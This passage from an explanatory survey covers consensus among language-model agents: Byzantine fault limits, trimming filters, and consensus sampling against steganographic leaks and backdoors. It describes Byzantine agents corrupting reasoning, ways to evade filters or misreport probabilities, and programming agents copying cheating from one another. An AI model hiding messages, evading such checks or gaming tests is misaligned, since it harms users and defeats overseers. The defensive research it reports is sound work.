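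Lieutenant 1 cannot tell the situations apart and so has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 always has to obey the order that came directly from the commander. So if the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats.

Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes the commander's order on to the other two, then follows the majority of the three orders it has received. If the commander is loyal, each loyal lieutenant receives the true order from both the commander and the other loyal lieutenant, so the true order has a majority even if the traitor lies. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they end up with the same three orders and make the same decision.

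In general, a group of N members can tolerate B Byzantine ones only if

N ≥ 3B + 1.

A group needs at least four members to reach agreement despite one traitor, seven despite two and ten despite three. Three generals cannot agree if one is a traitor, and if a smaller group could manage, they could too, by each simulating about a third of that group. Lamport and colleagues show that approximate agreement, such as getting loyal generals to attack within ten minutes of one another, is just as hard as exact agreement.

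The condition assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that members can tell when an expected message is missing. This last assumption makes the system synchronous, meaning there is a known limit on how long messages take. The messages are also unsigned, so a member can lie about what someone else said.

Signatures that nobody can forge remove that last possibility, though they prove only who wrote a message, not that it is true. If a treacherous commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the lieutenants can compare messages and see the contradiction. Both then hold the same two orders, so a fixed rule, such as retreating when orders conflict, makes them act alike. With signatures, loyal lieutenants can act alike on a single commander's order however many traitors there are. A joint decision still needs more loyal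 members than traitors, because otherwise the traitors could win the vote. This gives N ≥ 2B + 1, the figure that Pease, Shostak and Lamport had reached in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980).

Without a limit on how long messages take, no procedure can guarantee a decision if even one member may fail. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved this in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985). The other members can't tell whether a silent member has stopped working or is just slow. They may wait forever for it, or go on without it and later find that it was working and reached a different decision. Groups can still reach decisions, but no procedure can rule out getting stuck. They usually set a time limit, after which they ignore silent members. Jo and Park use one in their system and recommend a generous limit, because some models take much longer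 to answer than others.

### When language models play the game

*Can AI Agents Agree?* tested whether language models can reach agreement without a fixed procedure. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50 and has no reason to prefer one number over another. In each round, every agent sends the others a number and a short justification, reads theirs, and votes on whether to stop. A run ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counts as valid consensus only if all the honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

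The researchers ran the game 600 times without any Byzantine agents, using two models from the Qwen3 family.

| Runs without Byzantine agents | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| All 600 runs | 41.6% |
| Smaller model (Qwen3-8B) | 15.8% |
| Larger model (Qwen3-14B) | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |

Most failures occurred because the agents ran out of rounds, so the groups mainly lacked liveness. The limits that Lamport and Fischer and their colleagues proved cannot explain this, because every message arrived on time and every agent was honest. An instruction to adopt the lowest proposed number would have produced valid consensus almost at once. Instead, each agent could choose any number it thought would help, so it had to guess what the others would choose next.

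Warning the agents about possible traitors made agreement harder. The larger model reached valid consensus in 59.1% of runs when its instructions mentioned that Byzantine agents might be present, and in 75.4% when they did not. It also took about twice as long with the warning. Some of the gap may come from the other version of the instructions, which assured the agents that everyone was honest and cooperative.

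A different game shows a similar effect. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), four models chose between cooperating, which earned them 10 points each if all four did it and nothing otherwise, and a safe option worth 3. Before choosing, each model sent the others one word. In one setup, each model saw messages from only two of the other three. All four cooperated in 5% of rounds when the instructions explained this restriction, and in 100% when the software applied it without telling the models. The version without the explanation also left out the number of players, so the models may not have known that anyone was missing. In both studies, honest agents seem to have coordinated worse when they had a reason to doubt the others.

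*Can AI Agents Agree?* then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. A single Byzantine agent wrecked consensus, mostly by preventing agreement, and the honest agents rarely settled on an invalid number. The Byzantine agent must have kept the honest agents from settling on a number or from recognising that they had, because it could not block the vote to stop when only six of nine votes were needed and eight agents were honest.

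These Byzantine agents were also weaker than Lamport's traitors, because they had to send everyone the same message. With up to three of them, the groups were large enough to meet the 3B + 1 minimum. A suitable procedure could therefore have worked, but the agents did not find one by talking.

### Trimming the extremes

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) gave the agents part of such a procedure. Before an honest agent sees the proposals from the last round, software removes the B highest and the B lowest. The agent then chooses its next number from the remaining proposals.

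Suppose seven agents propose 0, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24 and 50, and B is 2. The filter removes 0 and 20 from the bottom and 24 and 50 from the top, which leaves 21, 22 and 23. This discards two reasonable proposals along with the two extreme ones, but every remaining number is sure to lie within the range of the honest proposals. With at most two Byzantine agents, at most two numbers can be higher than every honest one, and the filter removes the two highest. Likewise, at most two can be lower than every honest one, and the filter removes the two lowest.

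The filter also limits the damage when Byzantine agents send different numbers to different members. Suppose the honest proposals are 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24, and both Byzantine agents send 0 to one honest member and 50 to another. After trimming, the first member is left with 20, 21 and 22, and the second with 22, 23 and 24. Taking the average moves them to 21 and 23. The honest proposals were up to 4 apart and are now at most 2 apart, so repeated rounds bring them together.

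Anand and Pappas tested the filter with 15 honest agents and a growing number of Byzantine ones, all running on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model. The task was again to agree on a number from 0 to 50. Without the filter, groups agreed less often as Byzantine agents joined, and they often failed with well under seven Byzantine agents, the limit for 15 honest ones. Allowing 30 rounds instead of 10 did not reliably help. With the filter, the groups agreed close to 100% of the time.

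Designers rarely know how many members are Byzantine, so the researchers also tried a filter that always removed six numbers from each end. Each figure comes from only ten runs.

| Byzantine agents | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The filter helped even when every agent was honest. With 15 agents, it left at most three numbers to choose from, which makes it much easier for each agent to guess what the others will choose. Some of its success may therefore come from simplifying the task rather than resisting attack.

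The attack was also easy to resist. The experimenters told the Byzantine agents to propose numbers near 0 or near 50, which the filter is designed to trim, and did not tell them about the filter. The filter kept working with more Byzantine agents than the theory allows because the theoretical limit applies to the worst possible attack. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a cleverer agent could get past the filter by proposing numbers inside the honest range. In a network where agents could hear from only some of the others, the filter made little difference because the groups usually agreed without it.

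The results of the two number games are not directly comparable, because "valid consensus" means something different in each. Anand and Pappas count any run in which the honest agents end on the same number. If the honest agents start with 20, 21, 23, 24 and 25 and all end on 22, the run is valid by this test, but *Can AI Agents Agree?* would reject it because no agent started with 22. A run in which attackers got all the honest agents to move to 50 would also pass the looser test. That test measures only agreement, so the filter's success does not show that the groups met the stricter rule.

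### Do stronger models agree more easily?

Both games used small models, and the closest test of leading models had no Byzantine agents. In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026), GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models estimated how many workers a business needed in each of three roles. In one task, four agents each held a fact that the others lacked. In a harder task with six agents, the facts included two descriptions of the same contract, and a new contract and its cancellation. After ten rounds, the group's decision was the median estimate for each role. A group counted as agreeing if its members' estimates differed by at most one worker in every role.

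| Task | What the agents exchanged | Accurate decision | Agreement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining facts | Estimates and explanations | 92.1% | 92.9% | 91.7% |
| Combining facts | Estimates only | 3.3% | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| Reconciling facts | Estimates and explanations | 68.3% | 41.7% | 38.3% |
| Reconciling facts | Estimates only | 0.8% | 15.8% | 0.4% |

Strong models can therefore converge quickly when they exchange reasons, even though nobody asked these agents to agree. On the harder task, the result depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus groups were accurate and in agreement in 78 of 80 runs with explanations, while the three GPT-5.6 models did so in 10 of 120. In 30% of all such runs, the median was accurate although the members still disagreed. Such a group has a usable answer without consensus, because a fixed rule combines its estimates into one decision.

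Larger groups may also be less of a problem for strong models. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) found no group size at which reasoning models such as Claude Opus 4.8 would stop reaching consensus. None of this shows how leading models would do in the number game with a Byzantine agent present. El Mir and colleagues did include one in groups with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and full cooperation fell to zero. But the rules of that game guarantee this result. Full cooperation requires every player, so one player who never cooperates makes it impossible, however capable the others are.

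### Choosing among real answers

Scores for an exam answer or a piece of advice can be trimmed like other numbers, even though the text itself cannot. In the system of Jo and Park, evaluator agents give each worker's answer five scores from 0 to 20. Software then combines the evaluators' scores using a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to them. Making a false score more extreme moves an average further but not a geometric median, which depends on the direction of each evaluator's scores from it, not their distance.

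One of the paper's examples has nine evaluators, one of them Byzantine. The best answer received totals between 66 and 100 from the honest evaluators and 0 from the Byzantine one. A plain average would have given it 78.9 points, but the geometric median gave it 88.2. A Byzantine worker's answer received 100 from its accomplice and at most 39 from anyone else, for a final score of 28.5.

With eight honest evaluators, the system kept choosing an honest worker's answer until a seventh Byzantine evaluator was added, so a bare honest majority was not enough. The bad answers were easy to spot because they contained advertisements and altered figures. Even so, honest evaluators often disagreed. One answer received totals from 17 to 94, and a wrong answer ranked fourth of ten, ahead of a correct one in sixth. Such disagreements could let more convincing bad answers win.

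On 100 exam questions, the system got 71 right. Jo and Park compare this with 64 and 50 for two methods in which a leader proposes an answer and the others accept or reject it. They did not run those methods in full, but assumed the leader would propose an answer about a third or half of the way down the ranking. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of choosing the top-ranked answer over a mediocre one, but not whether the system would beat a plain majority vote among the workers. The evaluators' part took about 221 seconds however many members were Byzantine, while the leader-based methods took longer with each bad leader the group had to replace.

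Self-Anchored Consensus has no separate evaluators. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, a paper from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1. The agents then repeat four steps:

1. Each agent sends its answer to its neighbours.
2. Each agent scores the answers it receives, using its own model.
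3. It discards up to F answers, starting with the lowest-scoring, but only if they score below its own. F is the number of bad neighbours that the designer wants to tolerate.
4. It revises its answer using those that remain, or keeps it if none is better.

The receiver assigns the scores because a Byzantine agent can lie about its own reliability. Lee and colleagues compared their method with CP-WBFT, which relies on the confidence each agent reports. The Byzantine agents in their tests sent wrong answers and always claimed full confidence. Each test used seven agents, and the table gives the share of questions on which the majority of honest agents ended with the right answer.

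| Mathematics test | Main model | Byzantine agents | Self-Anchored Consensus | CP-WBFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 78.0% | 49.0% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 1 | 74.6% | 47.2% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 76.7% | 0.0% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6-sol | 3 | 93.3% | 10.0% |

The last row is one of the few tests of a leading model against Byzantine agents. It is strong evidence against trusting reported confidence, but weaker evidence that discussion helps. The four GPT-5.6 agents, a majority of the seven members, had all answered every question correctly before exchanging any messages, so an immediate majority vote would have been right every time. Six rounds of discussion lowered accuracy to 93.3% and took 91 model calls per question. The weaker models gained more. On MATH-500, the two weakest honest agents rose from 42% to 55%, and the four stronger ones from 68% to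 72%.

Three Byzantine agents in a group of seven is more than the 3B + 1 limit allows. The method does not contradict the limit, because it does not guarantee that the honest agents will all end with the same answer. It also depends on the agents' ability to check a calculation, whereas the generals cannot check whether an order is right. An agent that is confidently wrong may give its neighbours' correct answers low scores and discard them. Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of attack.

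When members choose from a short list of verdicts, a group can protect itself by requiring the winning verdict to have a clear lead. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) discovered that their own system needed this rule. Ten agents were judging whether evidence supported a claim about the climate. The eight honest agents split five to three in favour of "insufficient evidence" over "supported". Two Byzantine agents then voted for "supported", which tied the vote at five each. The published tie-break rule favoured "supported", so the verdict that most honest agents had rejected became the official one.

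If the winning verdict leads by more than B votes, it must also lead among the honest members, because Byzantine agents can add at most B votes to it. With two Byzantine agents, the lead must be at least three votes. This rule removed the error but reduced the share of claims on which the group reached any verdict from 90% to 72%. When the Byzantine agents could read the others' answers before voting, the rule reduced that share from 92% to 64%. Guaranteeing validity therefore reduces liveness. Requiring a lead of only one vote prevented the tie-break error with almost no loss of liveness, but it gives no guarantee against other attacks.

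### How do you trim a paragraph?

Texts can't be ranked from lowest to highest as numbers can, so a filter needs another way to decide which ones are extreme. The obvious approach is to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, as the mediator for compromise drafts does. Software can then find the centre of the group and discard the texts furthest from it. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) uses such a centre to pick the most representative of several answers.

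This works only if honest texts lie closer together than bad ones lie to the honest centre. Xu, Ounis and colleagues found the opposite when Byzantine agents gave the same verdict as the honest majority and cited real evidence, but corrupted the reasoning, for example by quietly stretching a claim to a longer period. They measured the angle between each text's meaning and the honest centre. The typical honest text was 30 degrees away, but one in ten was more than 57. The typical corrupted text was between 33 and 49 degrees away, depending on the attack. Any cut-off that kept nine tenths of the honest texts would also have kept most of the corrupted ones. In a trial on ten claims, corrupted reasoning got into the agreed set every time.

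Other filters did better. The table shows how many corrupted texts each one caught when the researchers set it to discard no more than about 5% of honest texts.

| What the filter compares | Corrupted texts caught |
|---|---|
| Distance in meaning | 0% to 8% |
| Words shared with most other texts | 38% to 80% |
| GPT-4o's rating of how well the evidence supports the text | 10% to 50% |

Counting shared words worked best, probably because changing "in one decade" to "in every decade" alters the words more than the general meaning. But the attackers did not know about this filter, and one that did could copy the other members' vocabulary. Because the filter favors agreement, it would also pass an unsupported statement that every member made. The samples were small, and the GPT-4o figures came from only ten claims.

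Changing the format of the answers helped more than changing the filter. When Xu, Ounis and colleagues asked for answers of at most six words, the typical honest answer was 1 degree from the centre, compared with 25 degrees for free text in the same experiment. Corrupted answers stayed at about 39 degrees. But honest answers that short are nearly identical, so a program can compare them word for word without measuring their meaning. For the notice about the water shut-off, the models could submit the street, the day and the hours as separate fields. Software could filter each field and insert the results into a fixed sentence. This would protect the facts, but the models would no longer be writing the text together.

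Even a perfect measure of distance could not distinguish a liar from a member that knows more than the rest. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) points out that an honest specialist may be an outlier because it saw information the others did not. In the water example, model C is the outlier and is right about Thursday. In the evacuation task, a filter would tend to remove the one agent that knew about the rising river. A group whose members hold different facts should therefore ask an outlier for its evidence before discarding its draft. If the members' probabilities are available, software can also check whether enough of the other models could plausibly have written the same text, which does not require finding a centre.

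## Can agreement between models make their output safer?

Agreement between models can make their output safer if enough of the models are safe, even when nobody knows which ones. A method called consensus sampling releases a text only if several models could have written it with similar probability. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, proved a limit on how often it releases something unsafe. The drawback is that the group abstains, giving no output, when its members do not agree enough. On long texts, it may abstain almost every time.

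The method targets harms that nobody can find by inspecting the output. A model could hide a credit card number in an ordinary-looking picture (steganography) or plant a security flaw in a long program. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that no inspector, however capable, can reliably detect some hidden messages from the output alone. The models' probabilities can still reveal these messages, because a model hiding a message gives its own output a much higher probability than ordinary models do.

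The idea started as a way to prevent copyright infringement. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) split the training data so that each protected work was in only one half, and trained a model on each half. For each possible output, their method takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities and rescales the results. Suppose each model recites a different memorised poem half the time and otherwise writes the same kind of text as the other. The combined model will almost never output either poem, because the model that never saw it gives it almost no probability. Kalai and colleagues extended this to groups in which some models may be hostile.

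### The algorithm

Suppose three models can produce two safe outputs, a and b, and one unsafe output, u. Models 1 and 2 are safe, and Model 3 is not.

| | a | b | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Model 2 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Model 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Average of all three | 0.333 | 0.360 | 0.307 |
| Median | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Average of the two smallest | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

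Picking a model at random and releasing whatever it writes would produce u about 31% of the time. The pointwise median reduces this to about 1%. It gives each output the middle one of its three probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A minority of bad models can't move a median far. But nobody knows an efficient way to sample from the median when the possible outputs are all the texts a model could write, so Kalai and colleagues use it only as a starting point.

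Consensus sampling needs only two things from each model: it must produce outputs, and it must give the probability of any output that another model produced. A designer chooses s, the number of the k models assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. The software picks one of the k models at random, and that model writes a complete output.
2. Every model computes the probability that it would have written this output. A language model does this by multiplying its probabilities for the successive tokens.
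3. The software releases the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k. Otherwise, it discards the output and starts another round.

If R rounds pass without a release, the group abstains. The models never exchange messages and do not end up with the same text, so this is not the kind of consensus that the Byzantine generals problem requires.

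In the example, let s be 2 and R be 3. If a model drafts a, the software releases it with probability 0.25/0.333, or 75%. The figure for b is also 75%, but for u it is only 0.01/0.307, or 3.3%. A round releases something with probability 0.25 + 0.27 + 0.01 = 0.53, so all three rounds fail with probability 0.47³, or about 10%. The final probabilities are:

| | a | b | u | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
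| Random model | 33.3% | 36.0% | 30.7% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling | 42.3% | 45.7% | 1.7% | 10.4% |

### The guarantee

A model's risk is the probability that it produces an unsafe output. Kalai and colleagues proved that

risk of consensus sampling ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models.

In the example, this limit is 3 × 1% = 3%, and the actual risk is 1.7%.

In the proof, f(y) is the average of the probabilities that all k models give an output y, and g(y) is the average of the s smallest. A round drafts y with probability f(y) and then releases it with probability g(y)/f(y), so it releases y with probability g(y). Because g(y) averages the s smallest probabilities, it is at most the average probability that the s safest models give y. Summing over all unsafe outputs, the probability that a single round releases something unsafe is at most the average risk of the s safest models. There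 are at most R rounds, so the total risk is at most R times that average.

The argument works for any set of outputs someone might call unsafe, so nobody has to define the harm in advance or be able to recognise it. It also holds whatever the other k − s models do, even if they are hostile and cooperate with each other.

The guarantee does not make the group safer than its safest members. Model 1 alone would produce u only 1% of the time, so a designer who knew that Model 1 was safe should use it alone. Multiplying the risk by R is tolerable when safe models almost never cause the harm. For example, if they would leak a given secret once in a billion outputs, tripling that risk would still leave it negligible.

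More rounds mean fewer abstentions but a higher limit on risk. With ten rounds, the group in the example would abstain only 0.05% of the time and release u 1.9% of the time. Adding more rounds would never raise the risk above that, because u makes up 0.01/0.53 of everything the group releases. The limit of R times the safe models' risk therefore overstates the risk when the models agree well. Kalai and colleagues also proved that no other rule can abstain less often without allowing a higher worst-case risk relative to the safe models.

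The choice of s matters more. If s is 1, the group needs only one safe model, but any model can veto any output. In the example, abstention would rise to 70%, and the group would output u 2.7% of the time because it would go through more rounds.

If the designer sets s higher than the number of models that are actually safe, the guarantee may be worthless. If Model 2 had the same flaw as Model 3 and s were still 2, consensus sampling would release u about 75% of the time, compared with 60% for picking a model at random. The method amplifies whatever most of the group favours, so it can do more harm than good when s is too high.

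### Tests on hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues first tested the method on strings of 64 random bits. One safe source generated 0s and 1s with equal probability, and another generated 1s with probability 0.52. The unsafe source fixed between 1 and 16 of the bits to encode a secret. Over 20,000 trials per setting, consensus sampling suppressed longer secrets more strongly. It barely suppressed a one-bit secret, which appears in half of all random strings. A 16-bit secret appears by chance in only about 1 in 65,000 strings, so a string that contains one very likely came from the unsafe source.

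The second test used Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images from tokens. Two sources made ordinary pictures from prompts such as "a lighthouse during a storm". A third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in its pictures, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150. The test applied consensus sampling once to each of 30 prompts for each value of R, with s set to 2.

| Rounds (R) | Abstained | Expected from the formula | Released a hidden number |
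|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 23% | 25% | 0% |
| 3 | 10% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Picking a source at random would have released a hidden number a third of the time. But the test was about as easy as possible. Both ordinary sources were the same model, so they agreed perfectly about every picture. The hostile source gave probability 1 to its own picture and 0 to all others, which made its pictures easy to reject. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe releases could be as high as 12%.

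### When safe models barely overlap

Consensus sampling is useful only if safe models often give similar probabilities to the same outputs. Their overlap measures this by adding up, across all outputs, the smallest probability that any safe model gives each one. It ranges from 0, for models that never write the same thing, to 1, for identical models. In the example, it is 0.45 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.95.

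If two of three models are safe, the chance of abstention after R rounds is at most (1 − overlap/2)^R. In the example, this limit is 14% and the actual chance is 10%. If the overlap were 0.2, the limit would take 22 rounds to fall below 10%.

Small differences between models can compound over a long text. Vyas and colleagues trained two language models of 350 million parameters on separate parts of one dataset. The average difference they measured corresponds to an overlap of about 0.85 at each token. If the overlap multiplied from token to token, it would fall to about one in seven million for a text of 100 tokens. The group might then need ten million rounds to answer half the time, and a guarantee that its risk is at most ten million times that of the safe models would offer little protection.

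The real overlap may be higher than this. Kalai and colleagues point out that a good model tends to continue in the style of the text so far, so two models that punctuate differently may still give similar probabilities to the rest of the text. Larger models may also overlap more than the models of 125 million parameters, whose overlap was only about 0.70 per token. Kalai and colleagues still regard low overlap as a crucial limitation.

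An independent test shows how much depends on the kind of output and on s. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) made groups of four models from Qwen2.5-7B. They trained all four to classify short spoken requests. They also trained some to give harmful medical advice and the others to give sound advice. The software tried up to 20 drafts for each prompt.

| Harmful models | s | Classifications released | Medical answers released | Harmful answers released |
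|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1 | 326 of 360 | 2 of 80 | 0 |
| 2 of 4 | 1 | 321 of 360 | 1 of 80 | 0 |
| 3 of 4 | 1 | 325 of 360 | 1 of 80 | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | 3 | 360 of 360 | 78 of 80 | 1 |

The harmful models gave bad advice in 49% to 58% of their answers when they worked alone. With only one model assumed to be safe, the group kept out that advice but also nearly all the good advice. With three assumed to be safe, the group was usable, which is the most encouraging result so far for free text. This result probably overstates how well the method works, because the three safe models had the same starting point and training data and differed only in their random seeds, so they would overlap far more than models from different companies.

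Harmless habits can also stop consensus sampling from producing any answer. In another test, Narang and colleagues trained one model to begin every answer with "Eagle:" and another to begin with "Topaz:". Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests because neither model would have written the other's opening word.

Narang and colleagues therefore check agreement at every token instead of once per text. Their most effective rule starts with the probabilities from the original model, from which all four models were trained. It raises or lowers a token's probability only if all four models changed it in the same direction, and then by the smallest of their changes. When one, two or three of the four models were harmful, this rule produced 3, 4 and 3 harmful answers out of 80 and never abstained. Another rule, which takes the lowest of the four models' probabilities for each token without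 using the original model, produced 8, 13 and 13 harmful answers.

The rule works even when most of the group is harmful because it falls back on the original model, which gave only one harmful answer in 80. It therefore suits a group whose members are all derived from one model that the designer trusts. It has no guarantee like the one for consensus sampling. Rescaling at every token can also hide how little the models agree about the text as a whole, as Chan and colleagues found with GPT-2.

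Designers can also try to raise the overlap directly by asking for short, tightly specified outputs, such as a chemical formula or a yes-or-no decision, which leave less room for differences in style. Kalai and colleagues also discuss multiplying each output's chance of release by a fixed factor, up to a maximum of 1. This makes abstention much rarer but weakens the guarantee by the same factor.

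### Flaws that several models share

If the models assumed to be safe share a flaw, consensus sampling does not protect against it. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, and an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than k − s models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, and some jailbreaks work on many models at once.

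Narang and colleagues measured the effect with a rule that gives each token the third-highest of the four models' probabilities, so support from three models is enough. The rule produced one harmful answer out of 80 when one model in the group was harmful, 13 when two were, and 36 when three were.

Correlated errors also limit how many wrong answers a group can avoid by abstaining when its members disagree. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had four models from different families answer only when all four agreed. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 95.6% to 99.5%, and the group still answered 85% of the problems. But unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 70.2% of the time on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects.

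### Repeated queries and missing probabilities

The guarantee applies to one prompt at a time, and the total risk grows with the number of prompts. If 100 prompts each had the 1.7% risk in the example, the chance of at least one unsafe output would be about 82%.

Agreement also limits how fast hostile models can leak secrets. Kalai and colleagues show that these models have no more influence than someone who receives R drafts from the safe models and releases either one or none. That is a choice among R + 1 options, so each response can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits. With three rounds (R = 3), the limit is 2 bits. A card number like the ones in the image test takes 67 bits, so leaking it in full would take at least 34 responses. This is strong protection for a single email but weak for an agent that sends thousands of messages a day.

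The earlier copyright method has the same gap. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) notes that the method's guarantee does not hold across many prompts, and proves that a model can satisfy the method's definition and still enable someone to copy a work word for word.

Like SAFE, consensus sampling needs each model's probabilities for text that another model wrote, and many commercial services do not provide them. Narang and colleagues combined models token by token through two online services, one of which returned the five most likely tokens at each step and the other up to twenty. These lists are often enough to choose the next token, but if even one token of a text is missing from them, the probability of the whole text is unknown. This probability is even harder to calculate for models that reason before they answer, because it depends on all the reasoning that could have led to the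 answer.

The guarantee holds for a model with any distribution, but the reported probabilities must also be true. Suppose Model 3 ran on someone else's server and produced u nine times out of ten, but the operator falsely reported a probability of 0.01 for it. All three numbers for u would then be 0.01, and the software would release u every time Model 3 wrote it. A designer therefore needs to run the models or have a way to check the reported numbers.

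### Sampling without abstention

A group that abstains gives up liveness to protect validity. This is acceptable only if giving no output is safe, but silence may harm a patient who needs urgent advice. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant called Reliable Consensus Sampling that always produces an answer.

The variant runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected drafts. If every round fails, it enters a "trace phase" and takes the s drafts that had the highest chance of release, or all of them if there are fewer than s. For each of these drafts, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities the models gave it, then releases the draft with the largest total. Ignoring the low probabilities stops hostile models from blocking a good answer by giving it a probability near zero.

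The paper proves that the risk is at most

R × average risk of the safe models + (1 − Z)^R × ρ.

Z is the chance that a single round releases something, which was 0.53 in the example, and ρ is the chance that the trace phase picks an unsafe draft. The factor (1 − Z)^R is exactly how often ordinary consensus sampling abstains. The paper treats the second term as negligible because it shrinks as R grows. This is reasonable when the models overlap well, but when they overlap very little, the term stays close to ρ. The bound then gives almost no guarantee in the cases where abstention had provided most of the safety.

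The danger shows in the worked example, where the trace phase raises the overall chance of releasing u from 1.7% to about 9%. Most rejected drafts are copies of u, because the software is much more likely to accept a or b. With k at 3 and s at 2, the trace phase keeps two of the three rejected drafts and releases the one to which a single model gives the highest probability. Model 3 gives u a probability of 0.90, so u is released whenever it is among the two, which happens in about 69% of trace phases.

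The paper's experiments simulated groups in which up to half the models were unsafe, with probabilities based on those of real Qwen models. These are the averages over all settings.

| Result | Consensus sampling | Reliable Consensus Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Response from a safe model | 12.6% | 77.4% |
| Abstention | 75.8% | 0% |
| Response from an unsafe model | 11.7% | 22.6% |

The paper presents the first row as a large gain in safety, but the measure in that row counts an abstention as a failure. The variant released a response from an unsafe model about twice as often per request as ordinary consensus sampling did. However, a smaller share of the responses it released came from unsafe models, compared with nearly half for ordinary consensus sampling. The variant is therefore preferable if the user must have an answer, and ordinary consensus sampling is preferable if a bad answer is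 worse than none.

Neither figure is a direct test of the guarantee, because the experiments recorded which model wrote each response, not whether the response was harmful. An unsafe model can write a response that a safe model would have been just as likely to write, and consensus sampling is designed to release such responses.

As a compromise, the paper also suggests that the software flip a coin after R failed rounds to decide whether to abstain or enter the trace phase. For services that hide their probabilities, it proposes that each model score every draft instead. The paper reports no test of this scoring method, and a well-hidden message would not affect the score a model gives a text.

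### Discarding the best answer

Consensus sampling does not distinguish a brilliant answer that only one model could have written from a planted flaw. If u in the example were a better solution that only Model 3 could find, the group would still release it only 1.7% of the time. Kalai and colleagues accept this drawback because a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards agency NIST adopted. It looked elegant, but the National Security Agency had planted a backdoor in it.

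If probabilities are the only evidence, any rule that releases more of Model 3's discoveries will also release more of its attacks. But a group often has other evidence. For example, a program can check a mathematical proof, whichever model wrote it, so there is little reason to discard a valid proof because the other models would not have found it.

The drawback of requiring agreement is therefore smallest for routine work where many answers would do and a hidden flaw would be serious, such as a standard piece of code for a bank. It is largest where the most valuable answer is unusual and nobody can check it quickly, such as an early warning based on information only one model has. It also grows as the models differ more in ability, because a strong model grouped with weaker ones can release little that the weaker ones could not have written.

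Kalai and colleagues suggest a way to recover some of the lost ability. Strong models would write short hints, and a small model that is unlikely to hide anything would use them to write the final text. Several strong models could also act as gatekeepers by judging whether the result is valid. A good idea could then reach the output even if only one model proposed it, while the small model's wording would leave less room for a hidden message. A hint could still be a bad idea, and Kalai and colleagues leave the design to future work.

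## Why do models drift to the same choice without being told to?

Models drift to the same choice because each one tends to pick whatever most of the others have picked, so a slim majority grows until almost everyone joins it. This happens even when the options are meaningless and nobody asks the models to agree. The same tendency can keep a group on a choice its members would seldom make alone. Programming agents copy cheating from one another in a similar way, although at least one model resists and early warnings help limit the copying.

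### Following the majority

In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) had agents choose between two meaningless options, "k" and "z". (*Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.) Half of the agents started with each option. At each step, software picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents and their current choices, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agent remembered nothing from earlier steps, did not see its own last choice and got no reward for agreeing. The software also swapped the two names at random so that a slight preference for one letter could not decide the result.

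In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents reached full agreement in all 20 runs, within about ten updates per agent. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never reached full agreement.

Let m be the share of agents holding k minus the share holding z. It is 0 for an even split, 1 if everyone holds k and −1 if everyone holds z. The chance that an agent picks k is then close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

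Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The majority force, β, measures how strongly an agent is drawn to the choice most of its peers hold. An agent is equally likely to pick either choice when β is 0, and follows even the slimmest majority when β is very large. The formula fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against a slim majority. Physicists use the same formula to describe how atoms in a magnet line up.

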